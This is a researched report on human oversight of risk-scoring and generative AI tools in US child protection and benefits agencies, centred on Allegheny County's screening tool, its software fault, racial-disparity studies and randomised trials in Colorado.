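# Human oversight of algorithms in child protection and welfare benefits, and its lessons for generative AI assistants

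## How overloaded services decide, and what a human check is meant to do

Human oversight of an algorithm is a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop what it does, whether in one case or across a whole system. Since the 2010s, public agencies that protect children or pay welfare benefits have used algorithms to rank families by risk, look for fraud and calculate debts. These agencies were often understaffed, and they usually promised that a person would stay in charge. More recently, some have added software that writes case notes or drafts questions for claimants. How much the person in charge can do about a wrong answer depends on ordinary details such as what the screen shows, how many files are waiting and who has to approve a disagreement with the algorithm.

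### From a phone call to a removal

In the United States, a child protection case usually begins with a call to a hotline. Teachers, police officers, doctors and other professionals make about 71% of the reports that agencies go on to examine, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal government's yearly count. An intake worker writes down what the caller knows. The agency then either screens the report in, sending it to investigation, or screens it out, closing it without one. Some states also have a track for lower-risk families, which offers help and makes no formal finding.

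After a report is screened in, an investigator visits the child, often within 24 hours if the danger looks urgent and otherwise within days. The investigator decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and what help the family needs. If the agency thinks the child is unsafe at home, it can go to court. A judge can place the child in temporary care during the investigation, and decides at a later hearing whether maltreatment occurred (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *How the Child Welfare System Works*).

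In the fiscal year ending September 2024, US agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports, screened in 47.1% of them, and concluded that 532,228 children were victims of abuse or neglect. These are federal figures, as relayed in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical commentary on them. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports that 167,730 children entered foster care that same year.

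Such counts reflect agency policy as well as harm to children. The share of reports that agencies screen in fell by more than ten percentage points between 2017 and 2024. Maine records more than ten times as many victims per 1,000 children as New Jersey, a gap that is unlikely to reflect a real difference in abuse, according to Child Welfare Monitor. An algorithm trained on these records learns what agencies did, which is only a rough guide to what happened to the children.

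Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe the screening step in one large county in the western United States. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers (frontline employees who assess families or claimants) meet for one hour to review up to four reports. That leaves about fifteen minutes per report to consider the caller's account, the family's earlier record, and any criminal or court history. Screening is a side duty that these staff do several times a month. On busy days the supervisor decides the overflow alone, so the attention a report gets may depend on the day it arrives.

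Workers at later stages have no more time. Across 43 states, investigation workers completed an average of 66 cases each in fiscal 2023, according to the Children's Bureau. That is more than one a week, each with its own visits, interviews and paperwork. Caseloads vary widely around that average. In Texas, the average daily caseload per investigator fell from 17.1 in fiscal 2022 to 9.6 in fiscal 2024, according to the *FY24 Q4 Report Card* from DFPS, the state's child protection department. By contrast, *Missouri child welfare workers say restructuring is putting children's safety at risk* (Quinn, 2026) reported soaring caseloads, rushed investigations and thousands of cases falling behind. Caseload pressure, meaning more cases than staff can examine properly in the time they have, varies with budgets, policy and the number of calls.

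### From a claim to an appeal

A benefit claim follows a similar path of application, check, decision and, if someone objects, appeal. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes this path for unemployment insurance in Colorado. A person who has lost a job applies and explains how the job ended. A caseworker checks whether the claimant earned enough in the qualifying period and lost the job through no fault of their own. The former employer gets a notice and may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging that the worker quit.

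A claim based on an undisputed layoff needs little further work. When the worker's and employer's accounts conflict, the caseworker has to send questions to one or both sides, wait for answers and perhaps write again, which can take weeks. Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, and many caseworkers keep private spreadsheets of questions to copy, paste and edit. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge. State and federal quality teams also audit a random sample of decisions every quarter.

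In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 46 million Americans relied on this programme, and the share of payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. Accuracy is also a problem. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of denials of food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy groceries, are incorrect. Figures like these are a large part of the case for automation, because a tool should be compared with the service as it runs now, with its tired staff and backlog. They also matter for the human check, because the people meant to catch a tool's mistakes are already making mistakes for lack of time.

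### Lipsky on discretion under scarcity

The standard account of this kind of work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He called teachers, police officers, social workers and benefits staff "street-level bureaucrats" because they are public employees who deal directly with people and have to interpret policy case by case. He contrasts them with a drill sergeant, who can march a platoon without knowing anything about each recruit. Social workers are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances, but they have so many cases that they are forced to process people in bulk.

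Staff cope by taking short cuts. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, they ration their time, favour applicants with the qualities their organisation likes, rubber-stamp applications and turn conversations into routines. On this view, staff couldn't do the job without short cuts, so the policy the public experiences can differ a good deal from the written one.

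Discretion lets a caseworker respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw, but it also means that two caseworkers may decide the same case differently. Agencies that adopt algorithms often hope, reasonably, for more consistency. But Lipsky's account gives reason to doubt the human check that comes with the algorithm. Reviewing a machine's output is one more frontline task, and staff under pressure will probably treat it like the others. A tool that saves time won't necessarily lead to more careful review either. Haim and Vaithianathan draw on Lipsky to argue that street-level agencies tend to use extra capacity to handle more cases at the same quality.

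### Tools that score, decide or write

Some tools produce a risk score, a number computed from past records that estimates how likely an event is. In the western county, supervisors could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a court or agency would remove the child from home within two years. The model used 460 pieces of information, mostly about the household's history with child protection. It was designed to exclude the new allegation, which the screening team did know about. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar score at its hotline since 2016, and a person still makes the decision.

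Other tools make the decision themselves, because their output takes effect unless someone steps in. The best-known case is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts after the government had removed the human check. A tool that produces only a score can also make the decision, for example if an agency automatically stops a payment whenever a fraud score passes 90.

A generative AI assistant uses a large language model to write text for a caseworker, such as notes, summaries or answers about rules. Magesh and colleagues built one in Colorado that suggests topics on which a claim needs more detail, then drafts questions for the claimant or employer, which the caseworker can edit or delete. The characteristic fault of these tools is hallucination, a statement in AI-written text that its source material does not support. An assistant might write that a father "agreed to attend"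 a parenting course when, in the recording of the visit, the social worker only suggested it. To catch this, someone has to compare the note with the recording or remember the visit well. An omission is even harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. A summary that leaves out an old injury can sway a decision even though the software recommended nothing.

### Who does the checking, and how it fails

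Only the caseworker handling a case can catch an error before that particular decision takes effect. But a caseworker sees one case at a time. If a tool goes wrong in one case out of fifty, or mostly for one group of families, each caseworker may see a few odd results but no pattern. The agency is responsible for finding the pattern, and it can audit random samples, compare outcomes between groups and switch the tool off. Courts, auditors, legislators and journalists provide oversight from outside the agency. They usually get involved late, but they can demand records and do not answer to the managers who bought the tool.

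Outside scrutiny can also give weight to concerns that people close to a service already have. In December 2026, Fresno County, California, promised changes to its child welfare system after a critical state audit. Members of the county's own foster care oversight committee said the findings reflected their concerns (Barahona, 2026, *Fresno County pledges change to foster care system after audit*).

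Every check also takes staff time. Missouri investigators told a reporter that new requirements for consultation, checklists and supervisory review were making cases slower to resolve while caseloads surged (Quinn, 2026, *Missouri child abuse investigators are overwhelmed again as new policies add*). An agency that adds a review step without adding staff must take the time from other work.

An override is a caseworker's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. For example, a caseworker might screen in a report that scored only 3 out of 20 because the caller described a baby with an unexplained bruise. Overriding may take more effort than agreeing. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval before overriding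 an algorithm they thought wrong. That extra step can deter a caseworker who has thirty files waiting.

The default decision is what happens to the case if the caseworker does nothing. One benefits office might send a debt letter on Friday unless a caseworker cancels it, while another might hold the letter until a caseworker confirms the debt. Both can truthfully claim to have a human in charge, but if nobody reviews the file by Friday, only the first office sends the letter.

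Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a caseworker might read "no previous concerns" in an automatic summary and sign the assessment, although the file holds two earlier reports under the mother's former surname. The opposite error is under-reliance, rejecting or ignoring machine advice that is correct. After a week of false alarms, a caseworker might close the next red flag unread, even though it is right. Magesh and colleagues note research in which people working with AI did worse than people or AI alone, particularly where the people struggled to judge how far to trust it. An agency cannot tell from its override rate which error its staff are making, because staff who agree with a tool 98% of the time may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking its output.

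### A thousand reports

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer. A hotline receives 1,000 reports, and 50 of them concern children in serious danger. A tool flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%).

| | Serious danger | No serious danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

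The 95 cases wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 10 wrongly passed over are false negatives. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right, even though the tool catches 80% of the dangerous cases, because serious danger is rare. If *p* is the share of reports that involve serious danger, *s* the share of those that the tool flags and *f* the share of the rest that it flags wrongly, then the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If 200 of the thousand cases were dangerous instead of 50, 67% of the same tool's flags would be right. If only 10 were, about 7% would be right.

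Now suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for each flagged file. Reviewing them all takes 22.5 hours, or roughly three working days. Ten minutes is enough to read the caller's account, look through earlier reports and perhaps ring the school. If the reviewer correctly clears 80 of the 95 false positives and mistakenly clears 2 of the 40 children in danger, investigators receive 53 cases, of which 38, or 72%, are serious. The review has spared 80 families an investigation and missed two children whom the tool had found. Arithmetic cannot settle whether that trade is acceptable, but the review clearly changes who gets investigated.

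At three minutes per file, the pile takes under seven hours, but the reviewer can read little more than the score and the top of the caller's account. If that is too little to tell a right flag from a wrong one, the easy course is to accept them all. Investigators then receive the same 135 cases they would have received without a reviewer, each now signed off. A more sceptical reviewer, who has noticed that most flags lead to nothing, might dismiss them all. That reviewer would be right in 95 of 135 cases, or 70%, but nobody would visit the 40 children whose cases were rightly flagged. Overall accuracy is an equally poor guide, because screening out all 1,000 reports unread is right 95% of the time, while following the tool every time is right 89.5% of the time.

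Neither reviewer sees the files of the ten children whom the tool passed over. Those files are among 865 that nobody has flagged, about one in every 87, and reading all of them at ten minutes each would take 144 hours. The agency could instead read a random sample of 100, which would contain one such child on average, though about three samples in ten would contain none. Without a sample, the agency learns of these children when somebody calls the hotline again or when one of them reaches a hospital.

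## Allegheny County: a risk score at the child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 its human services department began to show hotline staff a risk score for the families that callers report. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the department still uses and describes as the first of its kind in child protection (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The county has also shared its data with outside researchers, including some who later criticised the tool. Some of their work covers a period of more than two years when a software fault gave staff wrong scores, which made it possible to study human oversight under conditions that would have been unethical to create deliberately.

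### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect. The score plays a part only in these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of those that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan examined in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026).

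Before 2016, call screeners (the caseworkers who answer the hotline) relied on their own judgment. They could look a family up in the Data Warehouse, which links records from child protection and other county services, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found. The county could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners also rarely learned what became of the children. An older page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an analysis in which staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. "Risk" here probably means a model's estimate, in which case the figures show how much staff decisions differed from the model's estimates, but not which were right.

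Now the screener takes the call, records the allegation, looks up everyone in the household in the Data Warehouse and runs the tool. Screeners spend an average of 25 to 35 minutes taking a call and completing the report, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses earlier child protection reports, court and jail records, birth records and records of contact with other county services. The developers left race out, although screeners can often learn it from the caller or the records. The model then converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a 20 means that the estimate would have been in the top 5% of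 that group. Even among children with the top score, courts remove fewer than half.

The screener sees one result per household, based on the highest score among the children. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out the rules that turn this result into a default decision.

| Household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
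|---|---|---|
| Highest score 18–20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Screen in |
| Highest score 1–12, all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
| All others | The number | None |

A supervisor makes the final decision on every report. But staff need the supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk report and not to screen in a low-risk one, so they can open an investigation more easily than they can decline one. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. This keeps a high score from influencing the visit, but it also means the investigator can't tell the hotline when a score looks wrong.

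The model has changed several times. Version 1 also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years, and screeners saw the higher of the two results. The county later dropped the second prediction because repeat calls can have causes other than serious abuse or neglect. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents Version 2, which replaced Version 1 in late 2018. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe Version 3 as the most recent model.

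### A software fault that distorted the scores

When the tool looked up a family during a call, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. For example, a father with a jail record might count as having none. The scores screeners saw therefore tended to be too low, though some were too high. The fault lasted until February 2019, and screeners did not know about it.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff could tell when the tool's score was wrong. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one shown on the screen. In most cases the two scores were equal or close. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began nineteen months before the tool's launch. It excluded reports on which staff had no choice.

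The tool changed which reports staff screened in. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But among families whose correct score would have triggered the high-risk default, then called a "mandatory screen-in", the share that staff sent to investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

However, staff screened in only 66% of the reports that carried the "mandatory" flag. Where the flag was wrong, meaning that the correct score was below 18, they screened in 57%. Staff were therefore somewhat able to recognize wrong flags, but most of the wrongly flagged families still got an investigation. Some of them may have needed one, since a correct score of 17 still indicates considerable risk.

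The evidence on scores that were too low is more impressive. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. Investigators do not see the score, so their decisions are fairly independent evidence that the screeners had picked the right families. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, families who should have been flagged were about as likely to be investigated as families who were flagged. Staff corrected much less for scores that were too high, except in the top band.

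Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct information in the records, neither of which the faulty score reflected. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not test each condition separately to see which mattered.

Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing any mistake. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners at that time gathered the information and made a recommendation before running the tool. A screener who has already found four earlier reports in the file will lean towards an investigation whatever the score. If this explains the pattern, the protection came from having time to read the file and making a recommendation before seeing the score, and it would weaken if staff began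 with the score.

Screeners worked on one report at a time and compensated for many wrong scores without discovering that the tool was broken. The tool showed them only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a screener could have noticed a zero that contradicted the file. But they also warn that staff might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

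### New and experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without the score would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classified screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after it, and as junior if they had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Their models controlled for the type of allegation, the family's characteristics, the season and the supervisor.

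Senior screeners sent more families to investigation than newer screeners did when the displayed score and other characteristics were the same. Newer screeners followed the score more closely. This could be automation bias, but it could equally be sensible use of a helpful score by people with less experience. The senior screeners' higher screen-in rate does not show that their judgment was better.

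Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made a difference to how screeners handled faulty scores. Both groups were more likely to screen in a family whose score was too low. This is mildly reassuring about new recruits, but the comparison of wrong and correct scores stops in July 2018, when even the longest-serving junior screener had done the job for less than two years. It cannot show what happens once everyone at the hotline, including supervisors, has learned the work with a score on the screen.

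### What the screeners understood

The county gave staff a three-hour training session before the launch. It covered what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how well it predicts.

This does not seem to have been enough. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched screeners at work and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' research summary, that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some screeners ran the tool again with slightly different details to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. Screeners came up with their own theories of how it worked, some of them wrong.

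To decide whether to disagree with the score, screeners used the details of the allegation to form an explanation of the family's trouble, then judged whether the score fit it. But some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. Their supervisor told a reporter that his team had not had much input into the tool's development.

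Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), cited in the same summary, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. So the pressure did not stop people from overriding, though the figure does not count screeners who doubted a flag and let it stand. The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

In 2024 the department said it planned to add a training module for new staff and to tell screeners when their overrides had made results better or worse. Screeners had long lacked this feedback, and it is hard to learn when to distrust a score without hearing how cases turned out.

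### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They used data on 39,429 children and focused on the tool's first two years, from August 2016 to July 2018.

If the tool alone had determined which children were investigated, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points, somewhat smaller than before the tool existed. Cheng and colleagues concluded from interviews that screeners narrowed the gap by weighing the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. For instance, some gave less weight to a high score if they thought it mainly reflected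 a family's poverty.

The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. But the staff were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, while the model estimated the chance of removal over the next two years, a contrast that *AI Mismatches* (2025) also draws. A screener who closes a report on a family with a long record and a trivial new allegation may be making a good decision about the child's current safety, but scoring that decision as a two-year forecast can count it as an error.

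In April 2022 the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* brought this research to a wide audience. It reported that the tool had flagged 32.5% of Black children for a mandatory investigation in its early years, compared with 20.8% of white children. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, did not dispute the figures but called the comparison a hypothetical scenario "so removed from the manner in which this tool has been implemented". The county said staff could always override the tool, and Dalton said the tool would never make a decision alone. The county also objected that the data were old, so the researchers repeated the analysis on newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. In May 2022 the department published a response that called several points in the article inaccurate, followed by a reply from the Carnegie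 Mellon University researchers about errors in the coverage of their work.

Dalton is right that no family in Allegheny County has faced a fully automated decision. But the comparison still measures how much correcting the staff had to do. The county's defence depends on staff being free to disagree, but some of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt less free than the rules suggest.

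Families cannot check their scores themselves, because the county does not share them. A defence lawyer recalled that when a judge demanded to see one, the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton also worried that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they needed.

### The ACLU's audit of the design

In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, examined choices the developers had made before any screener saw a risk score. The analysis used the county's data, mostly reports from 2010 to 2014, and a version of the model in use in 2021.

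One choice was to give the whole household the highest score of any child in it. The audit gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the screener sees a high-risk household. The rule also makes high scores more common. About 15% of children score 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of three scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share much of their family record, so the real increase is smaller.

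The rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. One argument for the county's approach is that staff had to assess every child on a report long before the tool existed, but showing a separate score for each child would also have been consistent with that policy.

The audit also questioned some of the data. Someone in 27% of Black households had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households, and the model counted that record however old it was. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail would carry the mark for good. The ACLU retrained the model without the juvenile probation data and measured how well it ranked children by risk. The measure, known as AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a child whom a court later removed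 than to one who stayed at home. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Without the probation data the figure fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Taking out all the "ever in" items, such as any past stay in jail, also gave 0.737. (An internal county report from 2019 put the tool's AUC at 0.72, according to *Better Together?* (2025), which describes a trial of a similar score in Colorado.)

This is the audit's best argument because it uses the developers' own measure. If two models rank children almost equally well, accuracy is not enough to choose between them, and someone has to decide whether an old probation record should count against a family. However, removing such items would have reduced the racial disparity only slightly. Among households with at least five people on the report, the gap between Black and other families in the rate of high-risk flags fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage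 points.

The model also used records of mental health and addiction treatment. When the ACLU compared people who were identical on everything else the model considered, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with such a record scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which changes the default. The county has records only of people who used public services, which leaves out parents who could pay for a private therapist. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Concern about racial bias was one reason Oregon stopped using a tool inspired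 by Allegheny's.

### What later evaluations found

Cheng and colleagues mainly compared the staff with the tool acting alone. An agency deciding whether to buy such a tool needs to compare staff who have the score with staff who don't. Rittenhouse and colleagues made that comparison using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They calculated the scores earlier families would have had and checked whether the gap between Black and white families changed when the county introduced the tool.

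Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report that involved a Black child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, or about 30%. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap narrowed from 6.4 to about 3.3 points. It narrowed most for scores of 18 to 20, where the high-risk default usually applies, shrinking by 6 points, or 65%.

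This finding is compatible with the ACLU's. The ACLU's audit counted how often the tool would flag families, and found that it would flag Black households more often. But before 2016, staff were less likely to investigate high-scoring white families than high-scoring Black ones. A default that applies to everyone with a high score raises the investigation rate for both groups, but raises it more for white families, whom staff had been screening out more often. Rittenhouse and colleagues think that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to the investigations. Readers who see investigation mainly as protection will count that as progress, but those who see it mainly as a harm to families may not, because part of the gain in equality came from investigating more people.

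The gap in removals within three months also fell, by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The more demanding of two methods used abuse reports as a comparison group because the score never affects them. Under that method, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for missed cases, defined as screened-out reports where a child entered foster care within six months. These fell by about three per thousand reports in each group, from 15.0 to 11.7 for white families and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black families. The share of reports leading to an investigation that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black families and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white families. This share rose among abuse reports, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. The drawback was that more investigations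 of the highest-scoring families ended without a removal.

One weakness is that the overall gap in screening fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, and only the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. Another is that counting missed cases by later removals assumes that courts remove children when they have suffered serious harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removal decisions can be wrong or biased, but argue that the tool probably didn't change how often they are. The ACLU saw a deeper problem in that the tool influences who gets investigated, investigations lead to removals, and removals are then used to judge the tool.

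The published estimates have also become smaller. In a 2023 draft, the same three researchers estimated that the screening gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83% and the removal gap among investigated families fell by 73%. The samples and definitions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the county's research summary still cites the larger ones. A year before that draft, the Associated Press quoted an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm" on the disparity in investigations.

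The county also commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. The first was *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that decisions became more accurate for children whom staff screened in, and perhaps slightly less accurate for those they screened out. The racial gap in screening narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened.

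The second study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, reports that staff investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk families, and that the racial gap in removals disappeared. It marks neither the change in removals nor the 32% fall in the screening gap as statistically significant. The later period also includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of investigated families for whom the county opened services fell by a fifth, and it fell almost as much after abuse reports, on which the tool has no influence, so other policy changes clearly contributed.

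### Who studied the tool

Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2026 evaluation also built the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein disclose that the county hired them to build it, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data analytics company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead researcher, declares no such ties. The article's methods can be inspected, and it reports unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones. Still, it is the most favourable of the detailed studies, and an independent team has reason to repeat it.

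| Study | Decisions or reports studied | Relationship to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 2015–2017 | University team working with county staff; Chouldechova had co-written a paper on the tool with Vaithianathan |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016–2019 | University team; same connection through Chouldechova |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mainly August 2016–July 2018 | University team with data and access from the county |
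| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, second evaluation | January 2015–July 2016 and October 2019–March 2021 | University team that the county hired |
| ACLU | 2010–2014, and three months of 2021 | Advocacy group with data from the county |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–September 2019 | Two of the three built the tool |

Rittenhouse and colleagues published in 2026, but the decisions they studied end in September 2019, and Version 3 was in use for only the last three months of that period. None of these studies covers the hotline after March 2021. There is no comparable evidence from later years on how often screeners disagree with the score, or on how many of them have ever done the job without it.

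## Colorado and Northampton County: controlled tests of risk scores with caseworkers in charge

The studies of Allegheny County's hotline mostly compare the periods before and after the county introduced its risk score, so other changes could explain part of what they found. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which families' reports come with a score. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties and in Northampton County, and a fourth study uses a quirk in another county's software. The Colorado scores follow the Allegheny model and also run from 1 to 20, but the two Colorado counties attached no default decision to a high or low score, so caseworkers were free to disregard it.

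### Hospital visits in a large Colorado county

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a trial they ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five caseworkers went through the reports received since the last meeting. One member looked up records while another typed notes. After someone read the caller's account aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score for each child, with the highest most prominent, if the family was in the intervention group, and no scores if the family was in the control group. The team then talked until everyone agreed. A family stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

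The model relied mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Caseworkers could already look up nearly all the information it used. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score, but nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. Teams recorded a score in their notes in 73% of the cases where one was available, and some teams may have looked at the score without writing it down.

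Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to the children. This avoids the problem the ACLU raised about judging a tool by later removals. They counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after the first report in the trial, and one visit could count as several kinds.

| Type of visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Estimated change with the score | *p* |
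|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, emergency or trauma | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. The margin of error for the best-known result, the 21% fall in injury visits, runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

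Combining the six measures into one index of harm gives a clearer result, a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, though the weakest had a *p*-value of 0.10.

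Much of the benefit came from a small number of children. With the score available, the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children. The mildest case in that group was 2.6 standard deviations above average, so moving 0.88% of children from that level to the average would lower the mean by 0.023, nearly half of the whole effect. The others in the group were worse off. A result that depends this heavily on 20 children could easily look different in another year, although these are also the children screening most needs to find.

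The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 reports, leaving out about a third of the 6,852 children who had received a score and a random assignment. Most exclusions had ordinary reasons, such as a sibling already in the trial, but 481 children were excluded because of problems with the randomisation. The remaining intervention and control groups were similar at the start. A technical fault hid the score for 11% of the intervention group, and those children fared about as well as the control group, which is also reassuring.

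### Better choices without more investigations

Teams with the score investigated about the same share of reports as teams without it, roughly 30%. In both groups, the rate was nearly the same for high-scoring families as for low-scoring ones.

This is understandable, because the new allegation often determines whether to investigate, and the tool did not take it into account. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and does not allow one if the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, however long the record. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

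The scores did change which families the teams picked. Screened-out children later had less harm in their hospital records if the team had seen a score (by 0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). The agency did not investigate these families, so the likely reason is that teams with scores chose better which families to screen out. Among screened-in children, investigators found an injury in about 11% when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% in the control group.

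Grimon and Mills think the score shifted the teams' attention. Assembling a family's history from years of records takes effort, and the score condenses that history into one number. The team can then spend its few minutes on information that complements the score, such as who has custody or what has changed recently.

Imagine two families who both score 18. The first was investigated four months ago, and a new caller complains about an untidy kitchen. In the second, the mother's new partner has just moved in and the youngest child has bruises. A team focused on the families' long case files might visit the first family and close the report on the second. A team that takes the history as given might visit the second family instead and close the report on the first. That change would send the visit to the child who needs it without changing the number of investigations or the average score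 of the families investigated.

The teams' notes offer some support. With a score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). The reduction in harm also came almost entirely from the harder reports, where one would expect saving effort to help most. These were reports where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital.

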